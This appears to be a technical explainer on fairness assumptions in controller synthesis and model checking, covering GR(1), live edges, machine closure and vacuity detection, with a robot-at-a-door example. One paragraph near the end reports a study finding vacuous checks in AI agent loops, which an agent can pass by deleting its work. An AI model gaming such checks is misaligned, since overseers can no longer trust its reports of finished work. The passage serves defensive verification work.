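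For motion controllers, the assumption can be proved. *Context-triggered Abstraction-based Control Design* (Nayak, Egidio and colleagues, 2023) builds controllers using control Lyapunov functions, which assign each position a number that falls as the robot moves, until the robot is inside the target. Within the region where such a function works, the robot reaches the target in finite time if the model of its motion is right.

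The region S matters because driving steadily toward a target works only from places where the way is clear. In the running example, a sliding door separates two rooms. If the robot is in the left room, has to reach a target in the right one, and finds the door shut, it must first visit another target that opens the door. It must also avoid a third target on the way, because entering that one shuts the door again.

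Persistent live groups also combine more easily than live edges. Schmuck and colleagues note that a persistent live group remains one when the designer combines the model with models of other components.

### Disturbances that stop for good

A **co-live edge** is an edge that the environment may take only finitely often:

¬GF e, or equivalently FG ¬e.

*Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (Anand, Mallik and colleagues, 2023) introduced these edges for games in which a live edge would be the wrong assumption. In one example, the agent needs the play to stay within two vertices, v1 and v2, from some point on. A suitable live edge at v1 would guarantee this, but it would forbid the environment from staying at v1 forever, which would also meet the agent's goal. It is also enough to assume that the environment takes a different, harmful edge only finitely often, and this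 assumption still allows the environment to stay at v1.

Co-live edges suit disturbances with a limited supply. Schmuck and colleagues mention a robot arm that can't put infinitely many pieces into a buffer unless something empties it. At the door, the designer could make the edge "shut the door while the robot is in A" co-live:

FG ¬(inA ∧ X ¬open).

The door can still shut infinitely often while the robot is elsewhere, but only finitely many times while the robot is waiting to cross. If the robot keeps waiting, the door will eventually stay open long enough for a crossing of any length. The assumption would be wrong for gusts of wind, which stop and start again without end.

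Plain persistence, FG p, is too strong an assumption for most doors, but some missions require it. Suppose the door never shuts, and a sensor reports at each step whether a charger is in H or in B. The robot must eventually stay at the reported place. H and B are two moves apart, so whenever the report changes, a robot at the previously reported place is in the wrong place for at least a step. If the report keeps changing forever, no strategy can succeed, even though each place is reported infinitely often. The robot can succeed if the report eventually settles, by always going to the place currently reported.

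The robot in Nayak and colleagues' work has a mission of this kind. If the operator's command eventually settles on a target, the robot must eventually reach that target and stay there. The specification doesn't require the robot to reach and stay at any target while the operator keeps switching.

### Matching the form to the disturbance

The choice depends on whether the disturbance responds to the robot and how long the robot needs it to stop. Nothing the robot does affects the wind, so an assumption about gusts needs no condition on the robot's behavior, but it must guarantee a calm that lasts for the whole maneuver. If people in a busy corridor make room for a robot that stands and waits, weak fairness is enough. If they ignore the robot, the designer needs GF gap, where "gap" means an opening that lasts long enough for the robot to get through. For each disturbance, the table gives the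 weakest of the forms above that fits it and lets the robot finish.

| Disturbance | How it relents | Weakest form that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Gust, during a maneuver of n steps | Calm spells of at least n steps keep returning, whatever the robot does | Recurrence: GF(calm ∧ X calm ∧ … ∧ Xⁿ⁻¹ calm) |
| Jammed gripper | A grasp eventually succeeds if the robot keeps the task open and keeps trying | Strong weak fairness: (FG wanted ∧ GF attempt) → GF success |
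| Busy corridor | People eventually make room for a robot that stays and waits | Weak fairness: FG waiting → GF gap |
| Sensor that settles | The report changes only finitely often | Persistence: FG reportH ∨ FG reportB |

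## How does a synthesis algorithm use a fairness assumption, and what does it cost?

A synthesis algorithm treats the specification as a game on a graph and computes the agent's winning region, the set of states from which the agent has a winning strategy. A fairness assumption can enlarge that region because it lets the agent wait for something that the environment controls. Some forms of fairness add almost no computation, while others make even the simplest missions intractable in the worst case.

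### A game on six states

In the door example, a state records the robot's place after its move and the door's setting at the same step. The six states are H-open, H-shut, A-open, A-shut, B-open and B-shut. The recorded door setting does not affect what either player can do next, but the algorithm needs it to identify the steps at which the door is open.

The basic operation is the controllable predecessor, Cpre. For a set of states S, Cpre(S) contains every state where, for each way the environment can set the door, the robot has a legal move into S.

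For example, suppose S is the two B states. Cpre(S) contains both of them, because a robot in B can stay there. It doesn't contain the A states, because the environment can shut the door. If S also includes A-shut, then Cpre(S) contains both A states. If the environment opens the door, the robot crosses to B-open. Otherwise, the robot stays in A, and the next state is A-shut.

The algorithm applies Cpre repeatedly until the result stops changing. It can do this in two ways.

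A **least fixed point**, written μ, starts from the empty set and adds states. The formula μY. inB ∨ Cpre Y first adds the states in B, then those from which the robot can force a visit to B in one step, then in two, and so on. The result is the set of states from which the robot can force a visit to B in finitely many steps.

To compute a **greatest fixed point**, written ν, the algorithm starts with all the states and removes some. For νX. safe ∧ Cpre X, it first removes the unsafe states. It then removes the states from which the environment can force the robot out of the remaining set, and repeats this step until it finds no more to remove. From the states that remain, the robot can stay safe forever.

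Both processes end because the graph is finite and the sets only grow or only shrink. Roughly, μ corresponds to "eventually" and ν to "always", so "always eventually" needs one inside the other:

νZ. μY. (inB ∧ Cpre Z) ∨ Cpre Y.

This computes the states from which the robot can achieve GF inB with no assumption about the door. The inner fixed point finds the states from which the robot can reach B, and the outer one keeps only those visits to B after which the robot can reach B again. In this building a robot in B can stay there, so it can guarantee GF inB wherever it can guarantee delivery.

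On the six states, the inner fixed point starts with the two B states and can't add any others, because from H and A the environment can keep the door shut. Only the B states are winning, which agrees with the blocking counterstrategy.

### Waiting while the assumption is unmet

GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1, is the fragment of LTL that most work on robot synthesis with fairness relies on. Its liveness part has the form

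(GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ) → (GF g₁ ∧ … ∧ GF gₙ),

and it also allows conditions on the start and safety conditions for both sides. The patrol specification has this form, with one assumption and two guarantees.

Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, compute the winning region with three nested fixed points. For one assumption a and one guarantee g, the formula is

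νZ. μY. νX. (g ∧ Cpre Z) ∨ Cpre Y ∨ (¬a ∧ Cpre X).

A state can belong to the winning region for any of three reasons:

- **g ∧ Cpre Z:** the guarantee holds now, and the robot can move to a state from which it can achieve the guarantee again.
- **Cpre Y:** the robot can force the play into a state that the algorithm has already found to be closer to the guarantee.
- **¬a ∧ Cpre X:** the assumption's condition is false now, and the robot can keep the play inside the current set. This means "wait while the assumption is unmet".

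The fairness assumption enters in the last part. X is a greatest fixed point, so the robot may wait forever. If it does, a is false from some step on, so the environment has broken GF a and the specification holds. If the environment makes a true instead, the play must be in a state that satisfies one of the other two conditions, so the robot gets closer to g. Y is a least fixed point, so this can happen only finitely many times before the robot reaches g.

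With a = open and g = inB, the algorithm starts with Z containing all six states. The first inner computation begins with every state and keeps B-open and B-shut, because the guarantee holds there, and A-shut and H-shut, because the assumption is unmet there. It then removes H-shut, because if the environment opens the door while the robot is in H, the robot ends up in H-open or A-open, and neither is in the set. A-shut stays, because the robot can cross if the door opens and otherwise remain in A-shut.

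| Round | New states in Y | Size of Y | Why they are winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B-open, B-shut, A-shut | 3 | The robot is in B, or waits at the shut door |
| 2 | A-open, H-shut | 5 | From A-open, the next state is B-open or A-shut. From H-shut, the robot moves to A |
| 3 | H-open | 6 | The robot moves to A |

Y now contains every state, so Z doesn't shrink and the computation ends. All six states are winning under GF open, compared with two without it.

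A-open enters one round later than A-shut, even though the robot has the same options from both. A robot is in A-open if, for example, it arrived from H at a step when the door was open, too late to use that opening. The assumption's condition is true at that step, so the step doesn't count as waiting. The robot needs another opening, and the second round shows that it can wait for one.

The algorithm also yields a strategy. Bloem and colleagues store the intermediate sets and have the controller move to the earliest set it can reach, or wait inside X if it can't make progress. In the door example, the controller goes to A, waits, and crosses, as before.

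When there are several guarantees, the controller pursues them in turn, using a counter to track which comes next and advancing it each time it achieves one. For patrol, this counter is the only memory the robot needs. The computation for GF inH also takes three rounds, with 3, 5 and 6 states, so patrol is realizable from every state.

### Which assumptions fit into GR(1)?

Some assumptions that don't look like GF a still fit. Weak fairness is one, because it is equivalent to the recurrence condition GF(¬enabled ∨ taken). A persistence assumption fits once the designer moves it to the other side of the arrow:

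FG a → GF g = GF ¬a ∨ GF g = GF(¬a ∨ g).

The resulting specification has no assumption and one guarantee, which is that, again and again, either the robot achieves *g* or the environment makes *a* false.

More generally, each assumption and each guarantee can be any property that a deterministic Büchi automaton recognizes. Such an automaton reads the trace one step at a time, always has exactly one next state, and accepts if it visits certain marked states infinitely often. For example, "every request eventually gets an answer" needs only two states, one for "nothing outstanding" and one for "waiting". Early users of GR(1) had to write these automata by hand, which is laborious and error-prone. Morgenstern and Schneider (2011), in *A LTL Fragment for GR(1)-Synthesis*, automate this step. Their program checks from each formula's grammar whether it belongs to a suitable class, and if so, builds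 the automaton. The check can reject a formula that would have worked, but they found this almost never happens in practice.

Strong fairness, GF p → GF q, doesn't fit the form GR(1) requires of assumptions. Banerjee and colleagues note that the inventors of GR(1) left it out on purpose, because no known algorithm could handle it with as few nested fixed points as GR(1) needs.

Some quantities in robotics, such as distance and battery charge, can also take infinitely many values. Maderbacher, Windisch and Bloem extend GR(1) synthesis to handle these quantities. Their method computes predecessors with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas about numbers and other data can be true.

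### Safety rules hold even if the assumption fails later

If a specification is a plain implication, a single broken assumption makes the whole specification true, even if the robot has already violated a guarantee. Suppose the robot can bolt the door, a bolted door can't open, and the robot must never enter A while a person is standing there. The robot could enter A while a person is there and still satisfy the specification by then bolting the door forever, because the assumption GF open would be false.

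GR(1) games use a stricter reading, which separates the conditions into levels:

- If the environment meets its conditions on the start, the agent must meet its own.
- The agent must obey its safety rules at every step up to which the environment has obeyed its safety rules.
- If the environment meets its conditions on the start, always obeys its safety rules and satisfies all its recurrence assumptions, the agent must satisfy all its recurrence guarantees.

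The second condition doesn't involve recurrence. If the robot pushes past the person when the environment has not broken any safety rule, the robot has violated the specification, whatever happens to the door later. Violating a recurrence assumption can excuse only a failure to meet recurrence guarantees. The robot could still bolt the door to get out of its mission, because the mission is a recurrence guarantee.

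The two readings differ on whether a specification is realizable only when the agent can force an assumption to fail. If the environment can still satisfy all its assumptions after the agent breaks a safety rule, the agent risks violating the plain implication too. In the original building the robot has no bolt, so the readings agree.

### What GR(1) saves

Synthesis from arbitrary LTL specifications is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. A doubly exponential function such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ has a 309-digit value at n = 10. The standard method first turns the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, which can be exponentially larger than the formula, and then makes the automaton deterministic, which can cause a second exponential increase.

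GR(1) avoids this because the designer supplies conditions that are already deterministic or easy to make so. Bloem and colleagues show that the algorithm needs at most on the order of m·n·N² symbolic steps, where m is the number of assumptions, n the number of guarantees and N the number of states. A symbolic step applies an operator like Cpre to a whole set of states. Programs usually store such sets as binary decision diagrams, which compactly represent yes-or-no functions of many variables, so one step can handle millions of states.

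Running the three nested loops naively gives a bound of N³. Starting each inner loop from a result that an earlier loop computed, rather than from scratch, reduces the bound to N².

"Quadratic" here means quadratic in the number of states, which is itself exponential in the number of propositions. Twenty independent propositions give about a million states, and the square of that is about a trillion. GR(1) therefore removes only one of the two exponentials. Even so, Bloem and colleagues used it to synthesize an industrial bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which component may use a shared connection. According to Morgenstern and Schneider, the early GR(1) case studies produced the first real hardware blocks synthesized automatically from temporal logic.

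### The price of strong fairness

Adding strong fairness is expensive even if the mission is only to reach a target t. With assumptions GF pᵢ → GF qᵢ for several values of i, the specification is equivalent to

F t ∨ (GF p₁ ∧ FG ¬q₁) ∨ (GF p₂ ∧ FG ¬q₂) ∨ …

The agent wins if it reaches t or if the environment violates any one of the assumptions. A condition made of such alternatives is called a Rabin condition, and each alternative of the form "GF p ∧ FG ¬q" is a Rabin pair. Schmuck and colleagues point out that deciding whether the agent can win is NP-complete with the assumptions, but takes time linear in the size of the graph without them. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for any NP-complete problem.

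Synthesis becomes difficult when there are many assumptions. The best-known symbolic algorithm for k Rabin pairs on n vertices takes on the order of nᵏ⁺¹·k! steps. This is manageable for one or two pairs, but a realistic model may have an assumption for nearly every move of the environment.

Live edges are a special case of strong fairness that avoids the problem. Banerjee and colleagues show that changing one operator in the usual algorithm lets it handle any number of live edges.

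### The almost sure predecessor

The new operator, Apre, takes two sets of vertices. S is the region in which the play has to remain, and T is the set that the agent is trying to reach:

Apre(S, T) = Cpre(T) ∪ {v : v has a live edge into T, and every edge from v leads into S}.

The agent can therefore make progress from v in two cases: it can force the play into T in one step, or the environment moves at v and has a live edge into T. In the second case, the environment may delay taking the live edge, but all its other moves stay in S. If the agent can keep bringing the play back to v, the environment must eventually take the live edge.

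The algorithm for reaching a target becomes

νY. μX. target ∨ Apre(Y, X).

For example, the strong fairness assumption about the porter can be expressed in a game where each player has its own vertices. The porter has three, one for each place the robot can be, and the robot has six, one for each combination of its place and the new door setting. The live edge is the porter's move of opening the door when the robot is in A. The target is the porter's vertex with the robot in B.

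The inner loop starts with the target and adds the robot's vertices from which the robot can move to the target or stay there: A with the door open, and B with the door open or shut. With Cpre alone, the computation would stop at these four vertices, because the porter can always shut the door on a robot in A. Apre also adds the porter's vertex with the robot in A, because that vertex has a live edge to A with the door open. The loop then adds the remaining vertices, since the robot can go to A or stay there from each of them, so all nine vertices are winning.

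The algorithm needs the outer loop because a live edge is useful only if the environment can't escape before it has to take that edge. Suppose the porter can also throw the robot out of the building for good. The first pass excludes only the vertex where the robot is outside. It still counts the porter's vertex at A as winning, because S starts as the whole graph. On the second pass, the porter's vertex at A has an edge that leaves S, so it drops out, along with all the vertices that depended on it. The winning region shrinks back to four vertices. This is correct because the porter can throw the robot out on its first visit and then never has to open the door.

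Banerjee and colleagues give a nine-vertex example that shows both effects. The agent wins from three vertices without live edges and from six with them. It loses from the other three because one is unsafe and the environment can reach it from the other two.

The same substitution provably works for much more complex missions. For a mission with k Rabin pairs, the algorithm takes on the order of nᵏ⁺²·k! steps, regardless of the number of live edges. Turning each of the l live edges into another Rabin pair instead gives a bound of about (n + l)ᵏ⁺ˡ⁺¹·(k + l)!. With one pair and ten live edges, the factorial alone is 11!, or about 40 million, compared with 1 for the new method. GR(1) missions with live edges keep their quadratic bound.

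### Experiments with Fairsyn

Banerjee and colleagues implemented the algorithm in a tool called Fairsyn and tested it in three settings. The first used existing transition systems with up to 566,639 vertices, in which they chose the players' vertices, the goals and the live edges at random. They compared Fairsyn with a version that turned live edges into Rabin pairs. That version did not finish any game with more than four live edges within two hours, and some games had tens of thousands. Random games don't look much like real missions, so this test mostly confirms that turning live edges into Rabin pairs is impractical.

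The second test had a more realistic structure. Three threads of a network program share two queues, and a resource manager has to prevent deadlock. The live edges express the assumptions that the scheduler keeps running every thread and that every thread keeps taking each of its possible branches. The smallest version had 5.3 million vertices and took 7 seconds. The largest had 87 million vertices and 90 million live edges, and took 203 seconds on a 48-core computer. Fairsyn found the expected strategy of never letting new packets into one queue while the other is full.

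The third test was control under random disturbances. If a disturbance picks the next state at random, the designer can mark each possible outcome as a live edge. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the agent then wins from exactly the states where it can succeed with probability one. This holds even though live edges generally restrict the environment less than randomness does, because the graph's vertices already record all the history relevant to the mission, such as whether the robot is halfway through a two-step crossing.

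Fairsyn was much faster than StochasticSynthesis, an existing tool for such problems, on a model of a switch with two stable states. For the simpler of two specifications, on a game with about 110,000 vertices, Fairsyn took 1.3 seconds and StochasticSynthesis took more than 9 minutes. For the harder one, Fairsyn took 83 seconds and StochasticSynthesis took 16 minutes. StochasticSynthesis ran out of memory at 660,000 vertices, while Fairsyn solved games with 4.3 million vertices in 35 seconds for the simpler specification and 41 minutes for the harder one.

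### Which progress assumptions are cheap?

Schmuck and colleagues asked the same question about other kinds of assumption. They considered reachability games, in which the agent must reach a target, and parity games. In a parity game, every vertex has a number, and the agent wins if the largest number it sees infinitely often is even. Any LTL mission can be turned into a parity game, though the translation may take a lot of computation. The best algorithms for parity games take quasi-polynomial time, which grows slightly faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

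| Assumption | Reachability games | Parity games |
|---|---|---|
| None | polynomial | quasi-polynomial |
| Live edges | polynomial | quasi-polynomial |
| Co-live edges | polynomial | quasi-polynomial |
| Persistent live groups | polynomial | quasi-polynomial |
| Live groups, each with a single starting vertex | polynomial | quasi-polynomial |
| Live groups in general | NP-complete | NP-complete |

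The algorithm for co-live edges, which the environment may take only finitely often, is particularly simple. It deletes the co-live edges and solves the remaining game. The environment can still use those edges a few times to reach a state where it wins without them, so the algorithm restores the edges, finds every state from which the environment can do this, and removes those states. It then repeats the process on what is left. Each round removes at least one state, so there are at most as many rounds as states.

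Live groups, where the environment chooses which of several edges to keep taking, are the exception. If all the edges in a group start at the same vertex, the designer can replace the group with one live edge to a new vertex, where the environment picks among the original destinations. If the edges start at different vertices, the problem becomes NP-complete, even when every group has only two edges.

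The proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list contains at least one true literal (a variable or its negation). In the game, the environment repeatedly picks a clause and the agent answers with a literal from it. The environment then either lets the agent reach the goal or sends it back to the start. The live groups allow the environment to keep sending the agent back after it answers "x" only if the agent also keeps answering "not x". An agent that has a satisfying assignment never needs to give both answers, so the environment must eventually let it through. If there is no satisfying assignment, the agent has no winning strategy.

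This result affects ordinary robot models, because missions that need memory, such as the two-step crossing, produce live groups with several starting vertices. Schmuck and colleagues also show that games whose live groups come from combining components are no easier to solve in general, because every game with live groups can be built by combining an ordinary game with a small graph that has live edges. But NP-completeness describes the worst case, and a model with only a few groups may still be easy to solve.

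### Missions that end

A finite trace may be enough to describe the delivery, which is over once the robot has reached B. LTLf, a version of LTL for finite traces, is a common language for such missions, and synthesis is simpler in practice for LTLf than for LTL. The synthesis algorithm turns the mission into a deterministic finite automaton, which reads a finite sequence and accepts or rejects it. The algorithm then searches for a strategy that reaches an accepting state.

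The assumption about the environment must still range over infinite traces because, as Zhu and colleagues explain, the agent may need an unbounded number of environment moves before it can finish, as the robot does at the door. Over a finite trace, GF open ("always eventually open") would also hold exactly when the door is open at the last step, since no step follows it. A robot that could choose when the trace ends could then stop while the door was shut, making the assumption false and the specification true without a delivery.

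So Zhu and colleagues combine the two. The mission must hold for some finite beginning of the trace, while the assumption, GF α or FG α, applies to the whole infinite trace. Here α is a condition on the environment's variables alone. They take the mission's automaton as the game graph and first compute where the environment wins. Under a fairness assumption, the environment has to make α true infinitely often while keeping the automaton out of its accepting states:

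νZ. μW. the environment has a move after which, whatever the agent does, the play avoids the accepting states and either (α is true and the play is in Z) or the play is in W.

A stability assumption, FG α, reverses the order of μ and ν, because α has to hold at every step from some point on. Under either assumption, the agent wins from all the states where the environment doesn't. Both computations nest two fixed points instead of the three in GR(1), because the agent has to reach its goal only once and doesn't need the outer loop that brings it back.

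For delivery, with α = open, the algorithm needs to record only the robot's location. The set of states from which the environment might win starts as {H, A}. The environment can safely open the door while the robot is in H, but not while the robot is in A. If it keeps the door shut, the robot can stay in A forever, and the environment would never meet its assumption. The algorithm therefore removes A, and then H, because the robot can walk from H to A. No states are left from which the environment can win, so the robot can deliver from every state.

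Zhu and colleagues built two tools, FSyft for fairness assumptions and StSyft for stability assumptions. They compared both with Strix, which had won the LTL track of the 2019 synthesis competition. Strix ran on the same problems translated into LTL. On 1,000 randomly generated formulas, the new tools solved almost all the cases, while Strix solved only a small fraction. The new tools solved around 400 in less than a tenth of a second each, and Strix solved none that quickly.

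They also used 200 problems about a binary counter, half of them unrealizable variants. The environment may ask for the counter to go up by one, the agent may grant or ignore each request, and the goal is to set every bit to 1. The fairness assumption is that the requests never stop for good. The counters had up to 100 bits, but no tool got beyond 10 bits within the 1,000-second limit, and Strix stopped at 7. The specialized algorithm is therefore faster, but its running time still grows steeply with the size of the problem. Synthesis for LTLf is also 2EXPTIME-complete, and the automaton for the mission can be enormous.

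*Finite-Trace and Generalized-Reactivity Specifications in Temporal Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, 2021) allows richer assumptions. The assumption can be a GR(1) formula, such as GF p → GF q, together with safety rules. The method swaps the players, so the environment has to satisfy the GR(1) formula while preventing the agent from finishing its mission. An ordinary GR(1) solver can handle this game, and if the environment loses, the solver's counterstrategy is the controller the designer wants. The strong fairness assumption about the porter fits this scheme, with one extra proposition to record whether the robot was in A at the previous step. Several independent strong fairness assumptions wouldn't fit, because together they don't form a single GR(1) formula.

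The environment must obey its safety rules forever, but the agent must obey its own only until it completes the mission.

They tested their tool, GFSynth, against Strix on two robot tasks. In one, a robot delivers parts from a stockroom to workstations. It has to wait outside any station that is occupied, and the assumption is that each station becomes free infinitely often. Strix usually took about ten times as long as GFSynth and failed with five stations, which GFSynth could still solve. In the other task, a robot searches rooms off a circular hallway for a character called Nemo and has to film him for three time steps. The assumption is that if the robot infinitely often visits the rooms where Nemo can appear, it finds him infinitely often. In this task, the gap between the tools widened as the hallway grew.

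The published results cover only small buildings, with at most five workstations and four sections of hallway. When GFSynth failed, it failed while constructing the automata, before it started solving the game, so the fairness assumption was not the bottleneck in those cases.

Some variants of GR(1) synthesis need more fixed points. For example, *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* uses four to prevent the agent from winning by blocking the environment's assumptions.

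## How does fairness change the verification of an agent that already exists?

Model checking, the main method of verification, looks for environment choices that lead a finished controller to violate its specification. A fairness assumption rules out some of these violations.

### A path followed by a loop

A model checker combines the controller with a model of its surroundings into a single graph. In the door example, the states are the same combinations of place and door setting as in synthesis. Each edge stands for one door setting and the controller's response to it, so every infinite path through the graph is a trace that could occur.

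Suppose the controller fails the delivery mission, F inB, on some infinite path. The graph has finitely many states, so the path visits some state twice. The environment can repeat its choices between those two visits forever, which keeps the robot in a loop that never includes B. A failed delivery therefore always has a counterexample made of a finite path and a loop, which a program can print in full even though the trace is infinite.

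For other LTL missions, the model checker also builds an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that violate the formula, and runs it alongside the graph. An accepted trace passes through the automaton's marked states infinitely often, so it eventually returns to the same marked state at the same place in the graph, forming a loop. For a safety property, a finite path is enough to show a violation.

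### Two controllers at the same door

The patient controller waits in A until the door opens. The impatient controller, which has already failed one verification, returns to H whenever it is in A and the door is shut. The table gives the next state for each controller.

| Robot is in | Door opens (both controllers) | Door is shut (patient) | Door is shut (impatient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | A-open | A-shut | A-shut |
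| A | B-open | A-shut | H-shut |
| B | B-open | B-shut | B-shut |

The patient controller has only one loop that avoids B, from A-shut to itself. With no fairness assumption, the model checker returns a counterexample in which the robot goes to the doorway and the door then stays shut forever. The fairness assumption GF open excludes this loop because the door is never open on it. The patient controller therefore satisfies GF open → F inB.

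The impatient controller can follow two loops. In the first, it alternates between A-shut and H-shut and the door never opens, so GF open excludes this loop too. In the second, it alternates between A-open and H-shut. This is the counterexample from the earlier verification, which GF open does not exclude.

The environment can produce this loop without reacting to the robot, as the swinging door does if its rhythm happens to match the robot's. An engineer could assume more about the door, such as that it opens at random, and the robot would then get through with probability one. But changing one entry in the table makes the controller work at every door that keeps opening, so the counterexample is better evidence of a design fault than of a missing assumption.

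### How a program finds the fair loops

A fairness assumption can be put in the formula, so that "fair → property" is checked like any other LTL formula. This needs no special algorithm, but it can be slow when there are many strong fairness assumptions. A trace satisfies a strong fairness assumption, GF p → GF q, if either p eventually stops holding or q keeps recurring. Ten such assumptions give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of these two cases, and the automaton may have to distinguish them all.

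The alternative is to leave the property's automaton unchanged and apply the fairness assumption during the search for loops. The search uses strongly connected components, which are sets of states where each state has a path to every other. An infinite path in a finite graph eventually stays inside one component. To verify delivery, the program deletes the B states, finds the components that contain a loop, and checks whether any of them allows a fair loop.

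Under the assumption GF open, a component allows a fair loop if it contains a state where the door is open. If there are several recurrence assumptions, the component must contain a state satisfying each one. These can be different states, because a single loop can visit every state in the component. The patient controller's only component is {A-shut}, which has no open state and so allows no fair loop. The impatient controller's only component is {A-open, A-shut, H-shut}, which allows a fair loop because the door is open in A-open.

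Strong fairness takes more work, because a component that fails the test may still contain a smaller one that passes. Take the strong assumption about the porter,

GF inA → GF(inA ∧ X open).

The impatient controller's component contains A, but no move inside the component opens the door while the robot is in A, because any such move leads to B. A fair loop would therefore have to avoid A. The program deletes A-open and A-shut and searches again. Only H-shut remains, and it has no edge to itself, so there is no fair loop and the controller passes.

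Each round of this search takes time proportional to the size of the graph and deletes at least one state, so the search takes polynomial time. Synthesis is much harder, since strong fairness makes even reachability NP-complete. This is because synthesis requires finding a strategy that works against every environment, rather than a single bad path.

### A door that can jam

Now suppose the environment can also jam the door, after which it never opens again. With the patient controller, the graph has six reachable states: A-open, A-shut, B-open, B-shut, and the new A-jammed and B-jammed.

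The delivery claim still passes under GF open, even though a jam at the first step leaves the robot in the doorway forever. The robot can now loop forever at A-jammed, but the door is never open there, so the assumption excludes that loop along with the one at A-shut.

Other claims give stranger results. All three of these pass under GF open:

- G(jammed → F inB): if the door jams, the robot eventually reaches B.
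- G(jammed → G ¬inB): if the door jams, the robot is never in B from then on.
- G ¬jammed: the door never jams.

No trace with a jam satisfies the fairness assumption GF open, so the model checker excludes every such trace. Any claim about what happens after a jam is then vacuously true, including claims that contradict each other. The claim that the door never jams also passes, although the door can jam at any step in the model.

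### Machine closure

A fairness assumption causes problems when some finite behavior of the model cannot be extended to a fair trace. The assumption is machine-closed, or realizable in the usual terminology of model checking, if every finite behavior of the model extends to an infinite trace that satisfies it. Realizability of a specification is a different property, which requires the agent to have a winning strategy.

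Van Glabbeek and Höfner trace the requirement to Apt, Francez and Katz, who called it feasibility, and the name "machine closure" to Lamport. They write that the purpose of fairness is to reduce the set of infinite runs without altering the finite ones. Of the four criteria they review for judging notions of fairness, they treat only feasibility as compulsory. *Justness* (2019) extends the requirement to any criterion for deciding which paths count as complete runs of a system.

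The test uses the components again:

1. Build the graph of states that the controller and the environment can reach together.
2. Find every component that allows a fair loop.
3. Work backward from these components to find all the states that can reach one.
4. Report any reachable state that is left over.

In the jam example, {B-open, B-shut} is the only component that allows a fair loop under GF open. A-open and A-shut can reach it, so they also have fair continuations, but A-jammed and B-jammed have none. The graph has to include the controller, because a robot that bolts the door can also remove every fair continuation.

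A machine-closed fairness assumption can never help to prove a safety property. If the controller violates a safety property, it does so on some finite path, and machine closure guarantees that this path extends to a fair trace, which also violates the property. An engineer can therefore run the safety checks with and without the assumption. If a failing check passes once the assumption is added, as G ¬jammed does here, the assumption is not machine-closed. If no result changes, the assumption may still not be machine-closed, because the engineer may not have checked the safety property that would show it.

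One repair is to weaken the assumption to

GF(open ∨ jammed),

where "jammed" stays true at every step after a jam. Every finite behavior now has a fair continuation. Delivery fails, as it should, and the counterexample is the loop at A-jammed. The patient controller does satisfy the weaker mission F(inB ∨ jammed), which means that the robot delivers unless the door jams.

Because jams are permanent, the repaired assumption is equivalent to GF ¬jammed → GF open. This is a strong fairness assumption, which means that if the door is infinitely often free to open, it opens infinitely often. Conditions of this form tend to be machine-closed because they require only what can still happen. Van Glabbeek and Höfner prove this for processes written in a fragment of CCS, a formal language for concurrent systems. Their proof extends any finite run to a strongly fair one by performing tasks from a kind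 of priority queue that holds every task that has ever been enabled.

### Detecting vacuous claims

A claim can also pass because the situation it describes never arises. Suppose an engineer checks G(inB → F inH), which requires the robot to return to the hall after each visit to B. A controller that always keeps the robot in the hall passes, since the robot never visits B.

In 2001, Ilan Beer and colleagues described an efficient way to detect this. The model checker replaces part of the formula with something harder to satisfy and checks again. Replacing F inH with "false" gives G(inB → false), which means the robot is never in B. If this also passes, the requirement to return to the hall played no part in the original result, so the claim was vacuous. If it fails, the counterexample is a trace on which the robot reaches B. Researchers call this trace an interesting witness because it shows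 the original claim holding when the robot has entered B.

Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended the method to any part of a formula. The program replaces each part with "true" or "false", whichever makes the whole formula harder to satisfy. For instance, it replaces a part on the left of an arrow with "true" and a part on the right with "false". Checking each part takes one extra run of the model checker.

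When checking a claim under a fairness assumption for vacuity, the most useful part to replace is the property itself. Replacing it with false turns GF open → F inB into GF open → false, which passes only if the model has no fair trace. Certora's *Checking Specifications*, the documentation for a smart contract verifier, describes the same idea. The tool appends "assert false" to each rule, and if the rule still passes, no input reached the end of it. According to the documentation, vacuity in real examples often comes from a combination of requirements rather than from any one of them.

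Vacuity detection doesn't replace the test for machine closure. In the jam example, GF open → false fails, because the door can keep opening if it never jams. The delivery claim is therefore not vacuous as a whole, and the check doesn't reveal the two stranded states. It does flag G(jammed → F inB), since replacing F inB with "false" leaves G ¬jammed, which passes under GF open.

The same defect occurs in the automatic checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, tested 57 agent loops from their own released catalog and found 47 checks that passed when what they were supposed to examine was absent. An agent facing such a check can finish on its first attempt by deleting its work. One check for invented legal citations built its search pattern from its own list of references, so it never examined a made-up case in a law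 reporter that was not on the list.

A vacuous result doesn't always indicate a mistake. For example, an engineer may check a rule about fire alarms on a model that deliberately leaves out fires. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues mention reports that people doing verification don't regard every vacuity they find as a problem. Some definitions of vacuity also require slow algorithms, so a user may wait a long time for results of no interest.

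### Vacuity in the specification itself

These checks need a controller or a model to run on. In synthesis, the specification comes first, and an error in it carries over into the controller. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* adapts vacuity checking to this setting. A specification is inherently vacuous if it is equivalent to a simpler mutation of itself. For example, GF open ∧ G open is equivalent to G open, so GF open adds nothing.

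In *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Shalom (2020) developed this idea for GR(1), the fragment that robot synthesis uses most. They define several kinds of vacuity, including specification element vacuity, which concerns a whole assumption or guarantee, and domain value vacuity, which concerns a value in a variable's domain. For example, a designer might assume that a shut door stays shut at the next step and that the door is open infinitely often (GF open). Together these assumptions imply that the door is never shut, so the value "shut" is useless, although neither assumption excludes it alone.

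Their method reduces each question to LTL satisfiability. To check whether a guarantee follows from the others, a program can look for a trace that satisfies all the others but violates it. If there is none, the guarantee is redundant. Maoz and Shalom also define a vacuity core, which narrows down the cause of the problem so that the designer doesn't have to search the whole specification.

The paper's example of a lift shows how this works. Maoz and Shalom (2021), in *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications*, reuse the specification, which has three floors and a request button on each. For the bottom floor, it includes these two guarantees, where b1 is the request and f is the lift's current floor:

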